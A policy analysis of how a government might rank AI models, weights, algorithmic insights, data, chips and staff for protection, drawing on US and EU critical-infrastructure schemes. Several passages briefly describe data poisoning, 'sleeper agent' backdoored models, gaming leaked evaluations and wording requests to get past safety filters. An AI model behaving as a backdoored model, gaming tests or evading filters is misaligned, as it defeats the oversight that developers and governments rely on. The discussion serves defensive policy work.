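# Which AI models and resources should a government protect first? Criteria for a list of critical models

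## What a list of critical AI models is, and what it is for

A critical model list is a government's list of the AI models and related resources it means to protect first against theft, tampering and disruption. Officials in other fields have long ranked assets such as dams, ports and weapons technologies this way. No government has published a ranked list of AI models to protect, as far as official documents and news reports up to late November 2026 show. In June 2026 President Donald Trump issued the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) (NSPM-11), which ordered a strategy to secure "America's most critical AI systems". It names no such systems and gives no rule for choosing them.

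### What there is to protect

An AI model of the kind that powers a chatbot consists mostly of model weights, the numbers set during training. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training or being monitored by the developer. A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so a model can stop being one when better models come out. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights private and let customers send requests to models on company servers.

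Security specialists classify losses by which of three properties is affected: confidentiality (nobody steals the asset), integrity (nobody alters it) or availability (it is there when needed). The White House defines AI security using the same three terms.

Mistral, a French developer, has had a loss of the first kind. In early 2024 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the files of an unknown language model. According to The Decoder, a news site on AI, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had released a compressed copy of an old Mistral model. Despite its age, the model matched or beat the company's best open-weight model in most early tests by users. Such leaks cannot be undone. The research organisation RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, that involved one of the most capable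 models of its time.

Stolen access is a smaller loss than stolen weights, because a developer can cancel a login but cannot delete a copy of the weights from someone else's disk. In the spring of 2026, the American developer Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to about 40 companies. Fortune (2026) reported in April that unauthorized people had nonetheless gained access to it.

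To illustrate a loss of integrity, suppose a bribed engineer slips altered examples into a model's training data so that the model misses one kind of flaw when it checks software for a power company. The damage could last for years because nothing is missing and the service runs as usual. Members of Congress already worry about a similar problem in foreign models. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

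A US government directive, rather than an attack, made Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unavailable for nearly three weeks from 12 June 2026. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available as alternatives (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic promised to start restoring access the next day, in a notice reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026).

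The three properties do not matter equally for open-weight models. The weights are no longer secret, and no supplier can cut off a user who has already downloaded a copy. Integrity still matters, because somebody may have altered the copy a user finds online.

### Why rank at all

A government might prefer to protect every model, and it can simply tell companies to take ordinary precautions. Defence against foreign intelligence services is harder, because companies need help that they cannot buy. In NSPM-11, the White House told defence and intelligence agencies to offer willing companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, better security for data centres, and joint research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". This help requires analysts, investigators and secure buildings that the agencies also need for other work. Parts of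 the memorandum suggest that the agencies are short of such staff and facilities. It directs them to use special hiring and pay authorities to get AI staff, and it makes the planned high-security computing facilities depend on money from Congress. The memorandum does not estimate how many companies or models the help could reach, but the agencies cannot offer it to everyone who trains a model, because vetting each employee takes investigators' time.

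Protection also burdens the people who use the model. By June 2026 Anthropic was extending Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including water, healthcare and communications bodies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Each new organisation adds a way for the model to leak, but can also use it to find holes in its own systems before an attacker does. Fortune reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities. If the government had shut the model away in April, those holes might have stayed open for longer. A list that calls every model critical would put this burden on the users of every model, including the many models whose theft would hardly matter.

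A list of critical models would mostly cover assets that private companies own. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), writes in his part of Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, that the security agencies run on AI infrastructure that they do not own, did not design and could not replicate. A government can act on a ranking of its own bases by giving orders, whereas the help under NSPM-11 is for companies that want it.

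### Protecting a model, and protecting against it

A list of "critical AI models" can mean either the models that a government wants to protect or the models that it wants to protect others from. People in AI policy confuse the two lists, partly because the same model often belongs on both.

Mythos is such a model. Anthropic restricted it because of its skill at finding flaws, which would also make it worth stealing. Other models belong on only one list. An unremarkable model, some years behind the frontier, might sort emergency calls for most of a country's ambulance services (another invented case). It could not help anyone build a weapon, so no register of dangerous models would include it, yet losing it on a busy night would kill people. A real example of the reverse is Chinese open-weight models, which the House Homeland Security Committee found are already in wide use across the American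 economy, with much of this use hard to track. Washington may well want to protect Americans from these models, but it has no reason to protect their secrecy, which their makers gave up on purpose. In the same report, the committee also seeks to protect American models, recommending penalties for those who extract their capabilities. One method of extraction is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without obtaining the original model's weights.

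The two aims can also conflict, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. The government acted to keep the models away from certain people, but this cut off everyone who relied on them. Switching off a model is a success for an official who wants to limit what it can do in the wrong hands, but an official responsible for keeping important models running would expect the list to prevent it.

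Most existing schemes are meant to protect people from models. The European Union's AI Act has a category of "models with systemic risk", which puts duties on the developers of the most capable or far-reaching general-purpose models. The American category, the "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409, is based on a classified test of cyber capability. A government that adopted such a category as its protection list would have a decent first list of the models worth stealing, but it would miss the ambulance model.

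Lists with different purposes can even use the same threshold. A common threshold is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces the use of one figure, 10^26 FLOP. President Joe Biden's executive order of 2023 used it to identify models that the government wanted to be told about because of what they might do. It was used again in an American export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration withdrew that May, and in SB 53, a Californian safety law. In October 2026 Chinese officials proposed using it to identify models whose technology should not leave China without a licence. The figure measures the size of a training run, which is not enough to decide whether a government should protect a model or protect against it.

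### "America's most critical AI systems"

American AI policy has changed direction more than once. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from the developers of the largest models. In his National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024, the White House (2024) warned that misuse of AI could threaten national security and observed that the private sector held much of the necessary computing power and expertise. Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025 and, in Executive Order 14179 of 23 January, told officials to end the Biden measures that regulated advanced models, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* recounts. By 2026 his administration was growing more cautious. In June it issued Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to submit powerful new models for government review before release. On 5 June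 Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces NSM-25. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the signing calls the older memorandum outdated and burdensome, but Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change between the two (Nguyen and Horowitz).

Section 5(e) of NSPM-11 addresses the most critical systems. It gives the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the Director of the NSA 120 days to develop a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, in coordination with the Homeland Security, Energy and Treasury departments, "to ensure the confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of those systems. The deadline was 3 October 2026. No published strategy had been found by late November, but the officials may still have met the deadline, since the White House wanted to review the text before publication.

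This strategy will not necessarily produce a list. Section 5(e) orders guidance that sets "baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise", meaning the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. A baseline sets the same minimum for every system it covers and does not rank them, even though the sentence starts from the idea that some systems matter more than others. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become requirements in government contracts, which also points to rules for what agencies buy rather than to a national inventory. However, the officials had little reason to involve the Treasury if they were thinking only of military systems. The text supports either reading.

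Elsewhere, the memorandum's offer of help to companies covers "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", and its rule against vendors switching systems off covers the systems that American forces "depend on for their missions". Being cutting-edge, being depended upon and being critical are different properties, and nothing in the memorandum connects them.

A list may exist in secret. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, and a government has good reason not to show its rivals which models are most worth stealing. Little published since then indicates whether there is a list. Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not released its framework for frontier models as of 13 October 2026, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force",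 a task force with 120 days to report on AI risks and on standards for advanced models. Hindustan Times' account of its charter, in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, includes no list of models to protect.

China has come closer, though so far only in a draft. On 16 October 2026 its Commerce Ministry proposed export licences for the weights and unpublished know-how of certain large models. As ChinaTalk reads the draft, it covers models that pass any one of three thresholds: 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights), or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds the condition that the developer trained the model on "important data", a Chinese legal term for data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy.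 Under either reading, the draft does not rank the models it covers, and the licences would not apply to weights that are already public. The ministry publicly justifies the draft as protection against the models, and its spokesperson cited the risk that hostile groups could misuse the technology to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. The draft may plausibly also serve to protect the models themselves, but that is an outside interpretation. ChinaTalk says the controls on frontier models look mainly like protection of intellectual property.

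Three obvious criteria for ranking models are capability, dual-use potential and dependence. Capability is what a model can do compared with other models of its time. Dual-use potential is how far a model serves hostile as well as legitimate purposes. For a protection list, the relevant measure is what a thief could do with the stolen model that they couldn't do with models they can already get. Dependence is how much important activity would stop or fail if users lost the model or somebody corrupted it. These criteria often rank models differently. A new frontier model that its developer has shown to nobody may score highest on capability and dual-use potential but zero on dependence, because nobody uses it yet.

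## How governments decide which assets are critical in other fields

Since 2001 American law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a report for members of Congress, points out that this definition is based on the consequences of losing an asset. An asset can therefore be critical even if it is old, cheap and an unlikely target.

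Governments had trouble identifying critical assets long before the definition existed. During the Second World War, Allied planners searched for the factories and plants whose destruction would cripple the Axis war economy. They had persistent trouble finding them, and even when bombers hit the chosen targets, the economy often absorbed the loss. A government drawing up a protection list has the same problem, since it has to guess how a large system would cope without one of its parts.

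The 2001 definition is too broad to set priorities. American policy recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including dams, finance, food, healthcare and information technology, which together cover much of the economy. Governments that want a shorter list therefore add a stricter test.

### Section 9: catastrophe from a cyber incident

In February 2013 President Barack Obama signed *Executive Order 13636* (Federal Register, 2013) on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 9 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 150 days to identify the infrastructure for which a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects". The catastrophe could be to the economy, to national security, or to people's health or safety.

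This test is harder to meet than the one in the 2001 law because the harm must be catastrophic, not merely debilitating. The cause must also be a cyber incident, so a dam that only an earthquake could break does not qualify. However, a catastrophe in one region is enough. The phrase "could reasonably" requires a plausible account of how the harm would occur, but not an estimate of its probability. Section 9 sets no threshold for how many deaths or how much economic damage make a catastrophe. The Secretary decides that and must apply "consistent, objective criteria".

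Each sector has a federal agency with expertise in it (the Department of Energy for electricity, for example), and these agencies must give the Secretary the information needed to identify critical assets. Companies, state governments and outside experts can contribute through a consultation process. The Secretary then tells the owners of listed infrastructure, in confidence, that they are on the list and why. An owner who disagrees can submit more information and ask the Secretary to reconsider. The list goes to the President, and the Secretary must review it every year. The Department of Homeland Security's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk* (2018) confirms that the department was still doing this annually five years later.

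Under Section 9, the Secretary "shall not identify any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services". This matters a great deal for AI because a chatbot that people use on their phones looks like a consumer service, and a model that companies pay to use through a developer's servers looks like a commercial product. In the invented example of a model that sorts emergency calls for most of a country's ambulances, officials could list the ambulance service, since a cyber incident there could kill people across a region. They probably could not list the model if the service had bought it off the shelf, although an attacker might reach the ambulances through it.

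Section 9 gives no reason for the exclusion. Elsewhere the order calls for guidance that is "technology neutral" and that lets infrastructure operators benefit from a competitive market in security products, so the drafters may have been reluctant to single out particular companies' products. A government could not apply this exclusion to a list of AI models, because most of the candidates are commercial products.

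### Systemically important entities

In April 2024, Biden replaced the Section 9 list with a list of "systemically important entities". The *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024), usually called NSM-22, required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to identify these entities. They are organisations that control infrastructure whose "disruption or malfunction" could do "nationally significant and cascading" harm to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Harm cascades when one failure causes others, as when a power cut stops the pumps at a waterworks and hospitals run short of water.

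This list contains organisations, whereas Section 9 listed the infrastructure itself. The harm can now come from any cause, such as a flood, not only a cyberattack. But it must matter nationally, which may exclude some of the regional disasters that Section 9 covered.

Every two years, the agencies responsible for each sector assess its risks, and they can nominate specific organisations to CISA for the list. CISA considers these nominations alongside its own assessment of risks that run across sectors, consults other departments and, where appropriate, people outside the federal government, and then decides. The memorandum has no scoring formula, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it left the method to the agencies. The memorandum's passage on the list requires CISA to identify entities "regularly" instead of once a year, and does not repeat the owner's right under Section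 9 to ask for reconsideration. CISA does not publish the list. Federal agencies use it to decide whom to help first, and regulators are supposed to consider it "where appropriate".

The passage also does not mention commercial products or consumer services. Since information technology is one of the 16 sectors, CISA could probably list an AI company if officials concluded that its failure would spread through the economy. The list is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether CISA has done so.

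It is also unclear whether the list still exists. CISA reported that it had begun the work on an undated web page, *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. In March 2025, Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policy as a whole. According to *Trump ‘National Resilience Strategy’ Pushing Risk Management to States*, an article on the government technology news site MeriTalk, the review was to move policy from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one and hand more of the work to states and local governments. The order also gave officials 240 days, until mid-November 2025, to produce a National Risk Register that would describe and measure risks to infrastructure.

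The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that the documents due under the order were still not available. The White House released a resilience strategy in June 2026, a year after it was due. As late as 26 October 2026, CISA promised in its own strategy to support the White House "in developing" the register, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. None of these sources reports that Trump has revoked NSM-22 or confirms that CISA keeps the list up to date.

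Even if the President revoked NSM-22, the older duty under Section 9 might survive, because the memorandum did not repeal it. NSM-22 only provided that the new list would satisfy the old requirement. Without it, the Secretary of Homeland Security would presumably again owe the President a yearly Section 9 list, which excludes commercial products. Consultation for either list has also become harder. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended arrangements, in place since 2006, that let companies and officials discuss infrastructure in confidence. By early 2026 the administration was reportedly considering a replacement.

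The administration still favors ranking by consequence. In its October strategy, CISA plans to concentrate on infrastructure whose disruption would do the most harm to public safety, the economy and national security, and to give less priority to approaches that treat all hazards alike. The new strategy and the two earlier schemes share this main criterion but differ in what they list and which causes of disruption they count.

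### Europe's six criteria

The European Union spells out its test in more detail. Its Critical Entities Resilience Directive required each member state to identify its critical entities by 17 July 2026, in sectors that the directive's annex sets out. A state begins with a national risk assessment. It then looks for organisations that provide an essential service, that operate and have their infrastructure on its territory, and for which an incident would have "significant disruptive effects". Article 7 lists what a state must take into account when it judges how significant a disruption would be:

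- the number of users who rely on the service;
- how far other sectors depend on it;
- how severe the effects on the economy, society, the environment, public safety or health could be, and how long they could last;
- the entity's share of the market;
- the area an incident could affect, including across borders, with allowance for isolated places such as islands and mountains;
- how important the entity is for keeping up a sufficient level of service, given the alternatives.

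These criteria can rank the same companies differently. For example, one water company might serve two million people in a large city and be able to borrow supply from a neighbouring network within hours, while another serves 60,000 people on an island with no other source. The city company ranks higher on users and market share, but the island company ranks higher on isolation and lack of alternatives. The directive does not set weights for the criteria, so two governments could choose differently between these companies.

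States can also set thresholds, such as a minimum number of users. They must tell the European Commission how many critical entities they have identified for each sector and service, and report any thresholds, which they may present in aggregated form. The European Commission (2025) issued non-binding guidelines in September of that year to make the national choices more consistent, so whether the island company counts as critical still depends largely on its own government.

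A state has one month to notify an entity after identifying it as critical, and most of the duties apply ten months after the notice. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) therefore advised companies in late July to check immediately whether they were likely to be covered. For an entity identified on the last permitted day and notified a month later, most duties would apply from 17 June 2027. The entity would have to assess its own risks within nine months of the notice, take measures to protect its sites and recover from incidents, and normally report serious incidents within 24 hours of learning of them.

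States must review their lists at least every four years, which is a long interval for short-lived assets such as AI models. They must also tell any entity removed from the list that its duties have ended, so officials can correct a mistaken or outdated entry without leaving the company unsure of its position. NSM-22 has no such rule for its secret list, although a company that was never told it was listed would have little need for the notice.

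States identify critical entities in banking, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure, but the directive's duties do not apply to them, though national law may add some, because other European laws already regulate these sectors. The main law for finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), includes a separate scheme for the technology companies that financial firms depend on. European supervisors use quantitative indicators in two steps to decide which of these suppliers are critical, and they published their first list in November 2025.

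DORA is the closest of the four schemes to a list of AI suppliers. A bank may not discover how much it relies on another company's software until that company fails. Section 9 would exclude such a supplier's commercial products, but under DORA, European supervisors decide whether the supplier itself is critical. Unlike CISA, they also name the companies publicly. However, DORA covers only finance, so a supplier that mattered greatly to hospitals but hardly at all to banks would not be listed.

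A size threshold is simpler to apply than any of these tests. In April 2024 CISA proposed a rule that would require companies in critical sectors to report cyber incidents if their headcount or revenue exceeded a set level, or if they met extra criteria for their sector. Companies would work out for themselves whether the rule covered them, so officials would not have to nominate any. A company can also check its own headcount far more easily than it can predict a catastrophe. But headcount and revenue are poor indicators of what would fail if a company stopped working. The island water company, for example, might be too small for such a rule to cover. The rule was still a proposal in February 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security announced further meetings to hear comments on it.

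### How the National Asset Database filled up

The United States tried a much broader list before any of these. In February 2003 the George W. Bush administration told the new Department of Homeland Security to develop a uniform method for finding nationally critical facilities and to build "a comprehensive database" of them. Starting in 2004, the department asked states and territories for nominations. Its National Asset Database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006.

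The department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, examined the resulting database in 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of his report, the database listed petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear power plants and dams. The report described many entries as "unusual, or out-of-place" and not obviously critical. It also found no assurance that the database included the assets that were critical. That is worse than having too many entries, because officials could not use the database as a long list from which to choose a short one.

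Part of the trouble was that nobody had settled what counted as one asset. San Francisco entered its light rail system as a single item, while New York City entered its subway stations separately. Anyone who counted entries to see where help was needed would have found many times more critical transport in New York than in San Francisco, partly because officials had filled in the form differently. A list of AI models would have the same problem from the start, because a developer may offer the same underlying model in several sizes and versions. Officials would have to decide whether to list each version, the whole family or the company.

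The states' incentives probably made matters worse. Omitting a site that terrorists later attack is a serious mistake for a state official, while including a petting zoo does the official no harm. States will therefore tend to nominate too many sites unless someone else applies a firm threshold. This explanation fits the numbers, but it is an inference, and the Congressional Research Service instead attributes the failure to weak concepts and methods.

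### A shorter list that few people used

Congress responded in 2007 by keeping a national database and requiring a separate, classified list of "prioritized critical infrastructure", updated every year. The list was to hold only assets whose disruption or destruction would have catastrophic national or regional effects. Congress also told the department to check that the states' nominations met this threshold.

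To meet this requirement, the department set up the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program. After 2009 the programme judged each nomination against thresholds for four possible consequences: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and harm to national security. By May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, with 88 in Level 1, the more critical group, and 1,316 in Level 2. The whole list was less than 2 percent the size of the 2006 database.

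The tighter test seems to have kept petting zoos off the list, but it did not make the list popular. According to the Congressional Research Service, some states had declined to take part because of the cost and the technical demands. Several said that they lacked the expertise to work out what would happen if a complex system failed, which is what the thresholds measure. The perception that the list was not much use may also have discouraged them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the programme in 2022. Officials at CISA, which runs the programme, were among those who told the auditors that the results were "of little use", though the auditor's verdict across its various reviews was more mixed.

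In 2013 the same auditor had also found that the department's methods were improving but that it often changed the criteria and format for nominations. Each change makes more work for states, and an asset can drop off the list because the criteria changed, even if the danger is the same.

A narrow test therefore looks necessary but not sufficient. Without one, a list reached 77,069 entries, but the list of 1,404 shows that officials can apply a sensible threshold and still produce a list that few people use. The states also needed staff who could judge the consequences, and a reason to send in good information. Both should be easier to arrange for an AI list, which would have fewer candidates than a list of the country's infrastructure, although few people may be able to say what would fail without a given model.

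Federal agencies also maintain a broader dataset, Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data, which can fill a gap left by the narrow programme. It covers hundreds of kinds of site, including cruise ship terminals and some that most people would not call critical, such as truck driving schools. Emergency planners at every level of government use the data widely because they can look up what they need when a particular disaster happens, and an entry gives the site no special status. A government could keep a broad inventory of AI models for the same purpose, as long as it did not treat the inventory as a ranking.

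Lists can also be used in ways their makers did not intend. In March 2020 CISA issued guidelines on which workers were critical, to help states decide whom to exempt from COVID-19 workplace closures. CISA described the guidelines as advisory, but some states wrote them into their own policies, which gave them legal force there, and some business leaders cited them as their authority to stay open. State and local officials then had to settle disputes about who was critical. The makers of an AI list should expect companies to cite it in arguments that have little to do with security.

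### Protecting functions, and the problem of theft

Some American officials, disappointed with lists of assets, began instead with what the country must be able to do. Soon after Congress created CISA in 2018, the agency drew up 55 of these "national critical functions", grouped under the headings connect, distribute, manage and supply. Officials can work back from a function to the systems that support it, then add spare capacity so that no single site matters as much. Under this approach, the best outcome is that an asset stops being critical because something else can take over.

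This is a serious objection to ranking assets at all. If users of the ambulance model could switch to another model within minutes, the government might do better to pay for regular practice in switching than to guard the first model more closely. But some assets have no substitute and will not get one soon, and officials still need to know which of those to protect first. NSM-22 combined a list of important organisations with measures to make whole systems more resilient.

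Spare capacity also does nothing against theft. A second power station can replace the output of the first, but having a second model does not make a stolen copy of the first any less dangerous. None of the older schemes handles theft well, because their designers mostly worried about things that stop working. The European directive measures the disruption of a service. NSM-22 refers to "disruption or malfunction", which covers a model that is offline or altered but not one whose weights have been copied, because that model still works normally for its owner.

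Section 9 leaves more room to include AI models, because theft by hackers is a cybersecurity incident and the thief's later use of a model might have catastrophic effects. The prioritisation programme's fourth threshold, harm to national security, might also cover such a theft. To apply either test this way, officials would have to predict what a thief would do, whereas they can start from a map of the grid when forecasting which hospitals would lose power.

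The infrastructure schemes are therefore most useful for ranking models by how much people depend on them. Their tests would put the ambulance model high on the list if the government dropped the exclusion of commercial products. They could easily miss an unreleased frontier model, even if a foreign intelligence service very much wanted to steal it.

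## What could go on the list: models, methods, data, hardware and companies

Before officials can rank anything, they have to decide what kinds of thing are eligible. NSPM-11 contains a usable checklist in its definition of the "AI technology stack", by which the White House means the layers needed to develop and deploy AI:

- hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, cloud services and networking;
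- data pipelines and labelling systems;
- AI models and systems;
- the security measures that protect them;
- applications for particular sectors or functions.

The last item would cover the hypothetical model that sorts emergency calls, which officials could forget if they thought only of frontier models. Security measures belong on the checklist because someone who learns how a developer's filters detect dangerous requests can word requests to get past them. The definition does not mention researchers, their unpublished know-how or the electricity supply. The drafters did consider people, since another part of NSPM-11 offers companies help with vetting staff, but an official who used only the definition might overlook them.

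### Model weights

A model's weights are a target for attackers because they contain the results of almost all the expensive work. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Costs have risen since, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes training runs that approach $1 billion. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. RAND estimated the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief may be able to infer the architecture, which is the structure that the model's designers choose before training, from the weights.

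RAND's other reason for guarding weights first is that developers can do it. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a developer has a better chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. Most employees who use the model never need to read the whole file, so the developer can give them an interface that answers requests without releasing the weights. The architecture is harder to protect because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many more people need to know it.

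This argument is only about theft. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They left integrity and availability out of scope but acknowledged that both matter. A developer can keep spare copies of the weights in case it loses one, but these are less help against a subtle alteration, which might spread to every copy before anyone noticed.

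According to RAND, securing particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer has published them. The weights' integrity still matters, and a government could publish a digital fingerprint of the original file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that users could check their copies. Availability can also matter, because many users lack the hardware to run a large model and pay a hosting company to do it. If the host fails, those users lose their service even though the weights are still public. A government could therefore list an open-weight model because of the services that run on it, without spending anything to keep it secret.

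### Unreleased models

Developers often have better models in-house than the ones they sell. In the first half of 2025, Covino and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued on the security news site The Cipher Brief that the real risk to American interests was the theft of these unreleased models (*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*). They had in mind both future products that developers were still testing and specialised systems that developers built to speed up their own research and might never sell.

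Part of their case rests on timing. Experts at the time estimated that Chinese AI was 7 to 10 months behind American AI. Suppose that a rival is eight months behind the models on sale, and that a developer tests each new model for four months before release. A spy who copies the model on the day training ends gets it a year before the rival could have matched it, compared with eight months for a spy who waits for the release. AI Frontiers likewise argues that a country that wants to move from fast follower to leader has to steal internal models as soon as they are finished.

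A rival can also learn from a released model by distillation, without stealing the weights. It can't do this with a model that outsiders can't access, so it learns more that is new by stealing an unreleased model. According to Covino and Delaney, Chinese developers could transfer a stolen model's abilities to smaller, cheaper models, which would help them get around American export controls on chips. A stolen research model could also help them build the next generation of models. Covino and Delaney also warn of sabotage, since researchers have made "sleeper agent" models that behave well in tests and maliciously later. If someone tampered with a model in this way before release, every customer would receive the tampered version.

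The government may be unable to list a model because it does not know the model exists. Covino and Delaney feared that Chinese hackers could come to know more about America's best models than American officials did. The problem remained in the summer of 2026, when the America First Policy Institute called undisclosed models a loophole in the administration's June directives. In August, Defense One (2026) reported that an NSA official described the agency's talks with developers but did not disclose whether any of them had given it access to an unreleased system.

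These are good reasons to rank unreleased models above released ones for confidentiality, except for the failed experiments and half-trained versions that would be of little use to a thief. The useful unreleased models should also be easier to guard. RAND points out that a commercial model usually has to be online all the time, which limits how far its developer can isolate it, but an unreleased model has no customers to serve.

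### Algorithmic insights

Know-how is much harder to enclose. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may concern initial training, such as a better way to clean data. It may also be a technique used after that, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind the raters prefer. Other insights make a finished model cheaper to run.

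Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but a training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, and a thief needs only one of these. Valuable insights can also be small. Participants in the study's workshop said that an insight as compact as the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, could leak through a conversation at a party. Covino and Delaney recount that in 2023 an intruder into OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of the company's designs without needing access to the servers that held the weights.

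Stolen weights give a rival a working model it can use immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the rival trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival that had learned the core of RLHF before its inventors published it could have made each of its own language models considerably more usable. They therefore consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use an insight, but one without them could sell it to someone better equipped. The advantage ends, sometimes within weeks, when other researchers make the same discovery.

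The study suggests that theft could "compress years of AI progress", but it does not estimate the effect of stealing any particular insight. To show the value of better methods, it points out that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Its main illustration is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reached competitive results on several tests with reportedly a tenth or so of the usual computing power and budget. The example is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million left out its earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The example also shows what good methods can do for a company with fewer resources, not what stolen methods would do.

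The findings on how insights leak have a firmer basis, though they are still expert opinion. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty specialists in security and AI research judged which methods of attack were feasible for which attackers. The researchers compared these ratings with the strength of the available defences and checked them against published cases of espionage. They identified 44 methods of attack, including six specific to insights, such as drawing information out of employees in conversation and reading screens over people's shoulders. The study deals almost entirely with confidentiality.

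RAND's two reports are compatible, since the newer one assumes that a developer also protects its weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. Weights are easier to list than insights, because officials can point to a file and say who may open it. An entry for an insight has to describe the insight itself. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that a government that tried to define dangerous algorithmic secrets in its rules might give some of them away to foreign adversaries. A classified list would reduce this danger, but it might be simpler to list the team or company that holds the insight.

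### Data and tests

Most training data is a poor candidate for secrecy. Developers often collect it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND notes, so they do not control it exclusively. Exceptions include medical records, and worked solutions that a developer has paid experts to write.

An attacker may have more to gain by altering the data. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks in which someone plants malicious messages in the training data so that the model misbehaves when a particular event occurs after release. Developers cannot secure the public internet, so they have to check the data they collect and then protect it from tampering. In May 2025 the NSA and partner agencies published guidance on securing the data used to train and operate AI systems.

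Evaluation data, the questions and tasks used to test a model, is smaller and easier to secure. If it leaks, a developer can train a model to do well on the test without making it any better or safer. If someone alters it, officials might clear a dangerous model. The government's own classified benchmark for covered frontier models would be of little use once developers had seen the answers.

### Chips, data centres and suppliers

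The main worry with a data centre is availability, because nobody can copy it like a file. One fire or power cut can stop every model a site runs. Confidentiality also matters, because the servers hold a model's weights while it is running. A site is easy to enclose with fences and guards, but its power lines run far beyond them.

Governments can disagree about whether data centres are critical. *White House cuts data centers, batteries from critical technology list* (Mugglehead, August 2026) reported that the administration had removed data centres from the US federal list of critical technologies. That list names fields of technology, so officials could still treat a particular data centre as critical.

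Suppliers are harder to protect because the AI developer does not own them. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible even for amateurs, because AI developers build on open-source components that outsiders can tamper with. They thought weak attackers would find it much harder to interfere with hardware, since they would need physical access or contacts in manufacturing. A corrupted component that is widely used could affect several developers at once, so a free software library might deserve a higher place on the list than an expensive computing cluster when spare capacity exists elsewhere.

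### Key staff

Employees know the insights and often have access to the systems. The workshop participants considered spying through people the most serious threat, and they worried as much about careless talk at conferences as about bribery. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

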